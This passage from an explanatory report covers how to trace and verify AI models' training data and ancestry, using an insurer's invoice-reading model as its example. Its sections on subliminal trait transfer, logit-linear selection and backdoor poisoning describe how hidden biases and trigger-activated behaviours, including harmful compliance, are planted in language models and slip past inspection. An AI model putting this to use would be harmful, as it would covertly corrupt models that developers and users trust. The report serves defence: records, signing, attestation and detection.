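| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect far stronger and more dependable. Closely related models may also show this stronger effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect as the student learning to imitate a constant push on the teacher's internal activity. In its tests, a push measured in one variant of the OLMo 3 model also helped to predict the output of a sibling variant, but this did not work across model families.

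The traits can also be more useful, or more dangerous, than a fondness for cats. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports an experiment in which the teacher learned to count letters and then answered ordinary instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points in one set-up and 32.5 in another. A control student, trained on answers to the same instructions from a model without letter-counting training, stayed at the base model's level.

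### Why reading the data is not enough

To find what carries the preference, Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the training data with random ones that matched only how often the biased teacher used each number. Training on these series still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36% in OLMo models. Part of the signal is therefore a slight shift in number frequencies across thousands of series, and no single series looks odd. To notice the shift, an inspector would need to know which model wrote the data and how often the unbiased version of that model produces each number.

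Inspection works better on ordinary prose. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment, known as phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a preference for, say, the United Kingdom answered everyday instructions. Filters, including a model judge that knew what to look for, removed every answer that referred to it. The preference still passed to student models, even those from other model families. Later researchers found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and models could often spot.

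A third method, logit-linear selection, filters an existing dataset of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, without generating any new text. It keeps the pairs for which a hidden instruction would most increase a model's preference for the preferred answer. A student model trained on those pairs can acquire the instruction's bias. Every answer in the dataset could come from a reputable source, so the only evidence of interference would be a record of the filtering step that named the model and instruction used.

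A useful record of model-written data therefore includes the exact version of the generating model, its system prompt and sampling settings, and a link to the model's own lineage. The model's name alone would not have revealed the instruction to love cats. Testing the generating model doesn't fully replace knowing its history. When Tang and colleagues moved the preference statements from the end of a teacher's training documents to the start, the teacher remained about as biased but passed on much less of the bias.

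### The unnamed model in the invoice set

The insurer learns that a language model wrote 12,000 of the labels, and asks the contractor which one. The contractor asks the seller.

If the labelling model was the laboratory's open-weight model, it shares a base with the document-reading model, which is the riskiest combination. The contractor fine-tuned with LoRA, which raises the risk further. The insurer would want to know whether the seller had altered the labelling model and what instructions it ran under. If the labelling model was a hosted model from an unrelated family, a hidden trait is less likely to have passed to the document-reading model, but the insurer should check whether the provider's terms allowed training on its output.

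The seller may not know, perhaps because a freelancer did the labelling. The contractor can then have people relabel those 12,000 invoices, or drop them, and train a replacement model. That is affordable for a set of this size, but only if the seller recorded which labels the model wrote. Without that record, the contractor would have to suspect all 40,000.

The burst-pipe claim can be explained without any of this. The misread date is an ordinary error, and anyone who looked through the invoices would see its cause. Recording which model generated the data helps with problems that inspection can miss.

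### Two hundred and fifty documents

The less data it takes to do harm, the more detailed the records need to be. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word-pieces. This was meant to make the model write normally until it met the trigger, and then produce gibberish.

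The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The same pattern held when the researchers fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

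Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switches the model's language. The largest model in the study is small by current standards, so applying the constant number of documents to today's leading models is an extrapolation.

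Even so, the result makes percentages a poor measure of how complete a dataset's records are. If a developer can account for 99.99% of the 260 billion tokens (word-pieces) used to train the 13-billion-weight model, the remaining 26 million could still hold about 15,000 poisoned documents of the study's average length, some 60 times as many as the attack needed. Spot checks can also miss poisoned documents. A random 1% sample of the documents would include at least one of the 250 poisoned ones about 92% of the time, but a 0.1% sample would do so only 22% of the time, and the checker would still have to recognise the document as poisoned.

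Records that list only the source are also too coarse. An entry that says "Wikipedia" may be accurate even if an attacker edited the page an hour before the developer copied it. To find that page later, an investigator needs an entry for each document, with its address, the time of collection and its hash. For a billion documents, the hashes alone would take up 32 gigabytes, much less than the text itself.

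Such records make it possible to remove a poisoned document once someone discovers it, but they don't prevent poisoning, since a poisoned document can have a complete and accurate history. Souly and colleagues note that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data, and the insurer is exposed to that risk. If the seller later discovered that one of its labellers had tampered with 250 invoices, a record for each label would let the contractor remove that person's work, retrain the model, and tell the insurer which version to stop using.

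## Signing models and proving how they were trained

Even a complete record of the invoice set doesn't show that the contractor trained the document-reading model on it. The contractor could have used an older set, stopped training early to save money, or sent the wrong file. The insurer can ask for better evidence, listed here from least to most expensive: a signature on the model's files, a record of the training run from the platform that ran it, a report generated by the processor, or a mathematical proof.

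### Signing the files

A model usually arrives as a folder. It holds the weights, often split across several files, along with settings and a tokeniser, and a change to any of these can alter the model's behaviour. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing that covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

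1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file.
2. It writes the hashes into a list.
3. It signs the list and saves the list and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. Before loading the model, the user's program hashes the files again, compares the results with the list and checks the signature.

The publisher can sign with a certificate it already has, or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the developer or the training job proves its identity to the service and gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a transparency log, where the publisher can see if an insider has signed a model in its name. With Sigstore, nobody has to guard a secret key for years, but anyone who takes over the developer's account can still sign.

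NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its model catalogue, since March 2025, and describes NGC as the first major model hub to do this. The signature identifies the publisher, which may not be the developer. NVIDIA's examples include a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A user who checks the signature can confirm that NVIDIA released the files, but has to trust NVIDIA that the model came from Meta.

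Other hubs had done less by 2025. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, tried out a system that automatically signs each model at upload under the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) calls this an experiment and a prototype. Sigstore's announcement mentions Hugging Face only as a site that could add signing. Publishers can still post a signature on any hub, because a signature is just another file.

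The timing of the signature also matters. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later use, including when someone builds another model from it. NVIDIA signs just before publication and the Kaggle prototype signed at upload, so neither signature would reveal earlier tampering.

Checking at every use takes time. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, found that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor. Their software, which hashes on the graphics processor (GPU), was up to 269 times faster. The speedup matters to a company that loads models constantly, but the insurer loads its invoice reader perhaps once a day and can use the slower method.

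If the contractor had signed each delivery, the insurer could prove that the contractor had released the version that read the plumber's invoice.

### When the signed model isn't the one people run

Converting a signed model changes every hash, so the signature no longer matches. For example, many users run a quantised copy, in which each weight has been rounded, often to about four bits, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but a dishonest converter can sign a tampered copy just as easily. To connect the copy to the signed original, someone has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

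In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. None of the 198 that contained usable files recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the environment in which the conversion ran.

The missing details are few. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate files from four repositories that published their other inputs. They couldn't reproduce any of the main four-bit files from the published information alone. When they added a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit. Fixing the compiler setting also gave identical output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If the insurer wants a smaller copy of its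 invoice reader, it can convert the signed file itself and record the settings.

### A record of the training run

SLSA, the software supply-chain framework that defines attestations, also has a format for recording how a build service turned source code into a program. A fine-tuning run fits this format quite well, because it too takes inputs, runs a script and produces a file.

| SLSA field | Entry for the document-reading model |
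|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the fine-tuned weights |
| Build type | Fine-tuning with LoRA |
| External parameters | Training script, learning rate, number of passes |
| Resolved dependencies | Hash of the base model, root hash of the invoices, software packages |
| Builder | The platform that ran the job |
| Metadata | Run number, start and end times |

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a longer list for training runs, adding the data sampling rule, the random seeds, the accelerator type, the driver versions and a checksum of the training logs. Someone repeating the run would need most of these.

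SLSA's Build Levels describe how hard it is to forge the record. At Level 1 a record exists, but the contractor could have typed it by hand. At Level 2 a hosted platform runs the job, writes the record and signs it, so the contractor can't edit the record afterwards without breaking the signature. At Level 3 the platform must also keep its signing key where the training script can't reach it and prevent one run from interfering with another.

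A contractor that fine-tunes on its own workstation can reach only Level 1. Renting a GPU in the cloud doesn't change this if the contractor controls all the software on the rented machine, including the program that writes the record.

Even at Level 3, SLSA requires a complete list of external parameters but only a best-effort list of dependencies. For ordinary software, this might leave a minor library unlisted. In a training record, the dataset is itself a dependency, so a record could meet Level 3 and still omit the invoices. The insurer's contract should therefore explicitly require the invoices' root hash and the base model's hash.

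With those entries, the insurer would know which data the contractor's job used, as long as it trusts the platform's operator.

### Atlas: records backed by hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) reduces the need to trust the operator. It is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, so even its owner shouldn't be able to read or alter what runs there. The hardware can also sign a report of which code it loaded, using a key that the chip maker certifies.

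Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a system on this idea at Intel Labs. They note that developers had begun to use SLSA for fine-tuning, and Atlas is meant to cover every stage from data preparation to deployment. For the insurer's model, it would work as follows:

1. **Measure the inputs.** Atlas hashes the invoices, the base model, the training script and the settings.
2. **Run the job in a TEE.** The prototype uses Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine, so the training software needs few changes.
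3. **Sign the transformation.** When training ends, Atlas hashes the new model and writes a record that ties it to the inputs and the environment. It signs this record with a key generated in the TEE.
4. **Embed the parents.** The record includes the hash of the attestation for each input that passed verification. If the seller had made an attestation when it filtered the invoices, the contractor's record would contain that attestation's hash, and nobody could change the earlier one unnoticed.
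5. **Log the result.** Atlas sends the record to a transparency log.

The insurer would then check the signatures and compare the hashes with known good values. It would inspect the hardware's report to see whether the expected code had run, and follow the embedded hashes back through earlier steps.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT (a small and fairly old language model) and a reranker (a model that sorts search results by relevance). Training took less than 8% longer with Atlas, mainly because writing the records took time. They call this result preliminary and give no detailed timings, so it is a rough guide at best.

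Atlas assumes that the companies that train models, host them or produce the data might cheat, but that the chip maker's hardware, the log's operator and whoever does the checking can be trusted. It doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels, which reveal secrets through traces such as timing or power use. This is a serious omission because the company with the most reason to cheat may have the machine in its own building.

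The other gap is that the prototype's hardware report covers only the main processor, while nearly all the arithmetic in training a language model happens on the GPU. A dishonest operator could in principle interfere with the GPU's calculations without invalidating the report.

### Extending the protection to GPUs

Some newer GPUs can make signed reports of their own. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that in NVIDIA's version, the GPU derives its signing key from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware, and a chain of five certificates connects the report to NVIDIA. On Blackwell, a recent generation of NVIDIA chips, the customer checks the main processor's report and the GPU's together. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the hardware also encrypts the links between the processor and the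 GPUs, and between GPUs.

Large training runs are still harder to cover. In tests on a shared system of Blackwell B300 GPUs, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that customers could not yet get attestations for the software that manages the connections between GPUs or for the tables that route data across them. Fine-tuning a small model on one GPU avoids this problem.

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, fine-tuned models in this way, with Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100. They had to deal with the fact that a large dataset stays on an ordinary disk while the training software reads it in random order. Hashing the dataset once at the start isn't enough, since the machine's owner could swap some records afterwards. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record at the moment the training software reads it, and multiplies the results:

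H = h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n)

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, and the multiplication takes place in a finite number system so that H stays the same length. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, the records can be processed in any order without changing H. The calculation also includes each record's position, so the owner can't swap the positions of two records without changing H.

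The test used three models with 3.8 to 8 billion weights and about 52,000 examples, which is close to the size of the insurer's job. The measurements added at most 2.27% to the fine-tuning time on a machine already running in its protected mode. Chantasantitam and colleagues didn't measure the overhead of the mode itself. Spoczynski and colleagues cite an earlier test on Intel processors, without protected GPUs, in which that overhead was below 10%.

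The contractor could probably produce this kind of evidence today by renting one suitable GPU. Evidence of which base model and invoices went into the fine-tuned model would then come from the hardware as well as the contractor. The training job could also write the bill of materials, as the AIBoMGen tool does, and include the bill's hash in the hardware report.

PAL\*M can also certify a figure such as the share of invoices that were American. The seller would run a program that counts invoices by country, and the hardware would confirm that this program produced the figure from this set. The insurer would still need to check that the program counts correctly, because the hardware confirms only which program ran.

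### Proving the arithmetic

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. It lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers used in it. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a proof for fine-tuning with LoRA, the method the contractor used.

The contractor first publishes commitments to the model and the data. Like the published root of a hash tree, these fix the contents without revealing them. For each training step, the contractor then proves that it:

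- ran the model on the committed example and computed the error correctly;
- worked out correctly how each trainable weight should change to reduce that error;
- made exactly those changes.

The proof works with whole numbers, so the contractor has to convert the model's decimals first. Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. A technique called sumcheck lets the insurer check a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. In each round the insurer sends a random number, and the contractor answers with a simple formula that must agree with its previous answer. To get away with a wrong total, the contractor would need a very lucky random number. The chance of this is at most

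nd ÷ |F|

where d is the highest power in the formulas, usually a small number, and |F| is how many random numbers the insurer can choose from. In Liao and colleagues' system |F| is about 2²⁵⁴, so the chance is negligible. For functions that are not simple sums, the contractor proves that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. It can also generate the random numbers by hashing its own earlier messages, so the two companies don't have to be online together.

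| System | What the contractor proves | Largest model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 2025 | Every calculation in a step | 13 billion weights | 122–249 seconds per step, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments | Under 4 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | Every step, and limits on the use of each data source | Not reported | 17–31 seconds per step | Under 0.2 seconds for the whole run |

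The two systems' speeds can't be compared without a model size, though Akgül and colleagues' system looks much faster. It also combines the proofs of all the steps into one certificate of 4 to 6 megabytes, so the insurer would only have to check that certificate. Converting to simpler arithmetic made the fine-tuned model slightly worse at predicting text.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, estimate that proving a step in Liao and colleagues' system takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. For the insurer's job, one pass over the invoices gives the model 45,000 examples, because it sees each British invoice twice. With one example per step, as in Liao and colleagues' system, the training would take between an hour and a half and three hours, and the proofs would occupy one GPU for two to four months. The commitments cover intermediate results that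 change at every step, so the contractor may have to make new ones each time, which would raise the total to between five and fourteen months.

The computation needed to prove how a model was trained may fall quickly. Proofs that a model produced a certain answer, which are simpler, have already become much faster. Xia and colleagues list one system that proves 2.9 word-pieces a second for GPT-2, a model with 124 million weights, and a newer one, from the company Attestable, that proves 53 a second for a model with 31 billion. The two systems run on different hardware and make different security assumptions, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

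For this model, the insurer would gain little from the secrecy that makes these proofs computationally intensive, because it already holds the weights and the base model is public. Only the invoices are confidential, and a TEE can protect those while adding a few per cent to the training time.

### Cheaper checks: replaying steps and proving a score

If the contractor is willing to show its data to an auditor, the auditor can simply repeat part of the training. In the method of Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, the contractor saves the full state of the training at intervals and commits to a record of every step. Only then does the auditor choose which steps to repeat. If the contractor faked k of N steps and the auditor checks s of them at random, the chance of picking at least one fake is

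P = 1 − C(N − k, s) ÷ C(N, s)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 10 fake steps out of 200, checking 10 steps catches the contractor 41% of the time. The auditor would have to check 41 steps to reach 90%.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve these odds by checking more of the steps where the contractor's own records looked unusual. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the contractor cheated by changing the learning rate. When the contractor skipped steps instead, which left little trace in the records, the method was 38% slower than choosing at random. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of cheating to expect therefore can't count on saving time.

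Replay also requires the auditor to get exactly the same numbers as the contractor. Xia and colleagues managed this for 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, under carefully fixed settings.

A developer can also prove something about the finished model rather than its training. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a model, an auditor then picks test examples, and the developer proves the model's score on them. Because the auditor picks the examples after the commitment, the developer can't tune the model to pass. The proof takes an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training lasted. This estimate is the sum of measurements of separate operations, so a complete run might take longer.

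The insurer does not need this for its invoice reader, since it can run any test it likes. If the fraud company's model is a language model of this type, the company could prove how well the model does on claims the insurer selects, without handing over the weights.

### Which evidence to ask for

| Evidence | What it shows | Whom one must trust | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the files | The signer released exactly these files | The signer and whoever confirms its identity | Seconds or minutes per model | In regular use at NVIDIA |
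| SLSA record, Level 2 or 3 | The platform ran this job with these listed inputs | The platform's operator | Small, once the job runs on such a platform | Established for software, new for models |
| Hardware-backed record | This code turned these inputs into this model | The chip makers and whoever reviewed the code | Under 8% in Atlas; up to 2.27% in PAL\*M, on top of the protected mode | Prototypes on hardware anyone can buy or rent |
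| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every step's arithmetic is correct for the committed data | The mathematics and the proof software | About 1,000 times the training itself | Research, up to 13 billion weights |

The insurer should ask for a signature on every delivery, because signing takes almost no effort. A Level 2 or 3 record is also worth requiring if the contractor can use a platform that provides one. Hardware-backed records make sense when the contractor could gain by cheating, for example if it charges by the hour for training that the insurer can't see. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for this kind of job.

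The contractor in the burst-pipe case trained the model properly on the invoices it had bought, and the model would have passed all four kinds of check. The checks would have reliably linked the model to the invoice set, but the insurer would still have had to find out what was in that set.

The contractor also has to plan for this evidence before training starts. If it kept no records or saved states in February, it can't create a trustworthy account of that run in April. It could train again under better conditions, but that would normally produce a different model. The insurer would still have to look for signs of ancestry in the model that misread the date.

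## Testing a model's ancestry when records are missing

The contractor has told the insurer that it built the document-reading model from the laboratory's open-weight model. If the contractor kept no training records, the insurer has only the contractor's word for this, and a different base model could bring in a restrictive licence or a hidden backdoor. If the contractor delivered its LoRA add-on as a separate file, the insurer can start by hashing the remaining model files and comparing the hashes with those of the laboratory's published files. Merging the add-on into the weights changes the hashes, so in that case the insurer has to look for similarities between the two models that suggest they are related.

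### Declared family trees

Uploaders on Hugging Face can tag a model with the name of its parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used these tags to arrange 1.86 million models into family trees. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models in five generations, and some trees go back almost 40 generations.

The trees contain 191,072 links from a fine-tuned model to its parent, so about 10% of the models on the site are listed as fine-tuned from another model. The study's licence comparison covers 320,065 parent–child links, so quantised copies, merges and other derivatives add at least 128,993 more. Nobody knows how many of the remaining models have a parent that the uploader didn't name.

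Even where the parent is known, its description is a poor guide to the child's. The declared licence changed in 15% of parent-child links, usually to a more permissive one. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include its terms, but uploaders who changed it most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such rule. Derived models also listed fewer languages, and their model cards were about half as long as their parents'. About 30% of derived models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Two models with the same parent had metadata more similar to each other's than to the parent's.

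Software can fill some of the gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that more than half of the fields for licence and method of derivation were empty across 317,133 language models. Their program, SemFin, predicts the missing entries from a model's tags and the configuration file that a common software library needs to load the model. It predicted the model type correctly 97.7% of the time. Filling in the methods raised the number of traceable chains from 31,795 to 131,788. SemFin works along links that uploaders have declared, so it doesn't find hidden parents. A predicted licence is only a guess at what the uploader would have written, and doesn't give anyone permission to use the model.

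### Comparing answers

To find an undeclared parent, a tester has to examine the model itself. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, do this using only the model's answers:

1. Send the same T short, random prompts to the suspect model g, the suspected parent f and several unrelated control models.
2. Record the first token that each model produces.
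3. Work out how often the suspect and the suspected parent agree:

μ = (1/T) × (number of prompts on which f and g give the same token)

4. Do the same for the suspect and each control model.
5. Conclude that g derives from f only if μ is significantly higher than the figure for every control.

The test needs controls because unrelated models often agree too, and no fixed level of agreement proves descent. Adjusting the significance threshold for the number of controls keeps the overall risk of a lead arising by chance below 5%.

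Suppose the insurer's model agrees with the laboratory's on 41% of prompts and with the closest control on 38%. That lead is statistically significant with 3,000 prompts but not with 300. More prompts therefore reveal more true descendants, but they also reveal slight resemblances with other causes, such as similar training data. Nikolić and colleagues saw both effects when they tested more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. At 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80–90% of the derived models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. They achieved similar accuracy with 500 prompts by choosing ones on which the known models disagreed.

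The test assumes that a derived model stays close to its parent. The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in another. The test also assumes that the controls show how much agreement to expect between unrelated models. With only four randomly chosen controls, the share of positive results that were correct fell to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included many specialised models. The insurer should therefore include other invoice-reading models among its controls. Otherwise, two models could appear related only because both can read invoices.

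### Traces of the training order

Resemblance can also mislead because two models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own descendant. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. Their test instead looks for a trace of one particular training run.

A language model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers normally shuffle the training data, so the order is random, and a model with no connection to that run has no reason to favour the later texts. The tester takes n texts from the parent's training data and computes a rank correlation:

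ρ = rank correlation between [log p(xᵢ) − log p₀(xᵢ)] and tᵢ

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the suspect assigns to text xᵢ, and tᵢ is the text's position in the parent's training. Some texts are easier to predict than others, and subtracting the score that an unrelated reference model, p₀, gives each text corrects for this. The correction cut the number of queries needed about tenfold.

The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Its strength comes from

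t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.01 and 10,000 texts, t is 1, a result that chance alone would match or exceed 16% of the time. With a million texts, t is 10, and the probability falls to about 10⁻²³.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. They used 100,000 tokens per test for Pythia and 5 million for OLMo. The p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the models were unrelated, was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. In the three weakest cases, fine-tuning had also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

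The test also exposed an error in a published record. According to its documentation, the model pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but the test gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰ for the version with duplicates.

The main obstacle is that the tester needs the parent's training data in its original order, which most laboratories keep private. A laboratory can run the test itself, or disclose the order of one part of the data, such as Wikipedia articles. Outsiders would need to know that it hadn't changed the order afterwards to fit the suspect model. It could reassure them by publishing the root of a hash tree over the ordered data before that model existed.

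### Shared mistakes

*STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a test that needs no training data. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars trace inherited variants in the text to work out which copy came from which.

With Stemma, a tester asks the suspected parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions, rotating the order of the options. Stemma keeps questions that the parent gets wrong consistently and confidently, giving priority to those on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. It then asks the suspected descendant the best 40, each in four rotations, and counts how many of the 160 answers match the parent's. In one example, a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B matched that model's answer on 39 of 40 questions, while an unrelated Qwen model matched it on 10.

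Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. Nikolić and colleagues' test found 19.4% at the same threshold. Much of this gap comes from the chat templates wrapped around messages to many models, which change the first token of the answer even when the meaning stays the same. When every model received plain prompts, Stemma found 89.8% of related pairs and the best older method found 81.6%.

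The tester needs the parent model's probabilities for each option to build the question set, but only text from the suspect model. The set takes about four and a half minutes to build and 38 seconds to use. However, the benchmark counts two models as related if they belong to the same family, so a match doesn't show which one came first or whether both descend from a third.

### Tracing images to a model family

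Sometimes a tester has a model's outputs but cannot query the model. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for image generators. Its program, LineagePrint, feeds each image through a network trained to recognise generated pictures, keeps the features that best separate known generators, and averages them over a set of images. It compares this average, or fingerprint, with those of registered generators. If the fingerprint is too far from all of them, LineagePrint flags the set as coming from an unknown generator.

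LineagePrint flagged 66% of eight-image sets from 29 unregistered models and 2% of those from registered ones. These figures hold only if the comparison images have been compressed and resized in the same way as the images being tested. When the researchers used unprocessed images for comparison, the false alarm rate rose to 35%.

### Is the provider running the advertised model?

For the insurer's hosted model, the question is narrower: is the provider serving the right model? The provider could save money by quietly substituting a smaller model or a quantised copy of the right one.

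Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked three unofficial resellers that claim to offer well-known models (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026). They compared answers from 24 services with the fingerprints of known models, and 11 services failed. At two of the resellers, the service sold as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On services whose true model the researchers knew, the method wrongly failed 3% of genuine ones and missed 5% of substitutes. If all 24 services had been genuine, the method would have failed fewer than one on average, so chance doesn't explain the 11 failures. The method can still misidentify a substitute, because it compares answers only with the models on its list.

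Substitution is easiest to detect when a provider replaces a model entirely with a different one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish text written by full-precision models from text written by their eight-bit copies, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of outputs also did no better than chance when the provider mixed answers from the real model with answers from a substitute. Asking the model its name doesn't help, because the provider can secretly instruct it to give a different one. The probabilities the model assigns to each word are better evidence, but few providers disclose them in full, and the tester needs a copy of the real model for comparison.

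Later methods extract more information from the text. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that about 72 well-chosen queries can detect a four-bit copy that answers 10% of requests. That test used a very small model and a harsher form of quantisation than Cai and colleagues used, and another prompt failed to detect the same copy.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to detect substituted models without flagging honest providers that run the advertised model with different settings. It scores 200 replies by how surprising each would be if the advertised model had written it. It then adjusts for shifts that affect the whole batch, such as a higher temperature (a setting that makes the output more random), and counts the replies that still stand out. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of replies were replaced, the method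 caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 tests. But under ordinary user settings, it never detected one version of Qwen's previous release being served in place of the current one.

API-TAIL requires the weights of the advertised model, so the insurer can't use it on a proprietary one. The insurer could instead save a large sample of the hosted model's answers when it signs the contract and compare new answers with them every month. It could check the fraud company's scores the same way. If it found a change, it would have reason to ask the provider about it, though the cause could be innocent. The insurer would also have to compare the answers statistically rather than look for exact matches. When Cai and colleagues ran two open-weight models themselves with randomness turned off, the outputs never exactly matched those from commercial providers of the same models.

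A provider that recognises test questions can send only those to the real model. Cai and colleagues therefore favour a hardware report generated by a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the machine that answers the requests. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, the TEE reduced output by less than 3%.

### Where ancestry tests fail

LineagePrint's results on models with documented parents show how unevenly family traits survive:

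| Model | Documented relation | Base | Image sets traced to the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamShaper-XL | Light fine-tune | SDXL | 100% |
| Animagine-XL-3.1 | Heavy style fine-tune | SDXL | 0% |
| FLUX.1-lite-8B | Distilled | FLUX.1-dev | 96% |
| SD3.5-large-turbo | Distilled | SD3.5-large | 1% |
| FLUX.1-dev with Krea-dev | Merge | FLUX.1-dev | 99% |
| FLUX.1-Krea-dev | Variant | FLUX.1-dev | 0% |

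Heavy retraining weakens ancestry tests most consistently. In one family tree, LineagePrint traced lightly modified descendants and merges to their base in 551 of 576 sets, but it traced heavy style fine-tunes in only 1 of 360. Distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one, left a clear trace in one case in the table and almost none in another.

A merged model has at least two parents, but a test that picks the nearest relative identifies only one. When Chen and colleagues studied merges of two image models, a blend with 75% of its weight from the second parent was still slightly closer to the first because it had kept the first parent's image decoder. When only the decoder was swapped, LineagePrint attributed every Stable Diffusion 1.5 set to version 2.1.

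Nikolić and colleagues' test and Stemma both rely on the assumption that nobody is trying to evade them, which someone trying to hide a model's origin could exploit. Stemma's questions come from a public exam set, so a dishonest developer could train a model to answer that exam differently.

A test also can't identify a parent that isn't among its candidates. If the contractor started from an obscure model that the insurer didn't think to include, the most similar candidate may be a cousin, and the test may identify it as the parent with high confidence.

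### Screening a million pairs

A 1% false-positive rate sounds low, but its effect depends on how many of the pairs are really related. Suppose a model-sharing site uses Stemma to screen a million pairs for undeclared ancestry, and 1,000 of them are related:

| | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 878 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 122 | 989,010 |

Only 8% of the flagged pairs are related. In general, if π is the share of pairs that are related, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the probability that a flag is correct is

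πd ÷ (πd + (1 − π)f)

In Stemma's benchmark, 98 of the 770 pairs were related, so the same error rates would make about 93% of flags correct. For 90% of flags to be correct on the sharing site, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000, which is too low to measure with the benchmark's 672 unrelated pairs.

The training-order test works much better with numbers like these. At a threshold of 10⁻⁸, a million unrelated pairs would produce 0.01 false alarms on average. But the site could run the test only for parents whose training order it knew.

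### Checking a declaration

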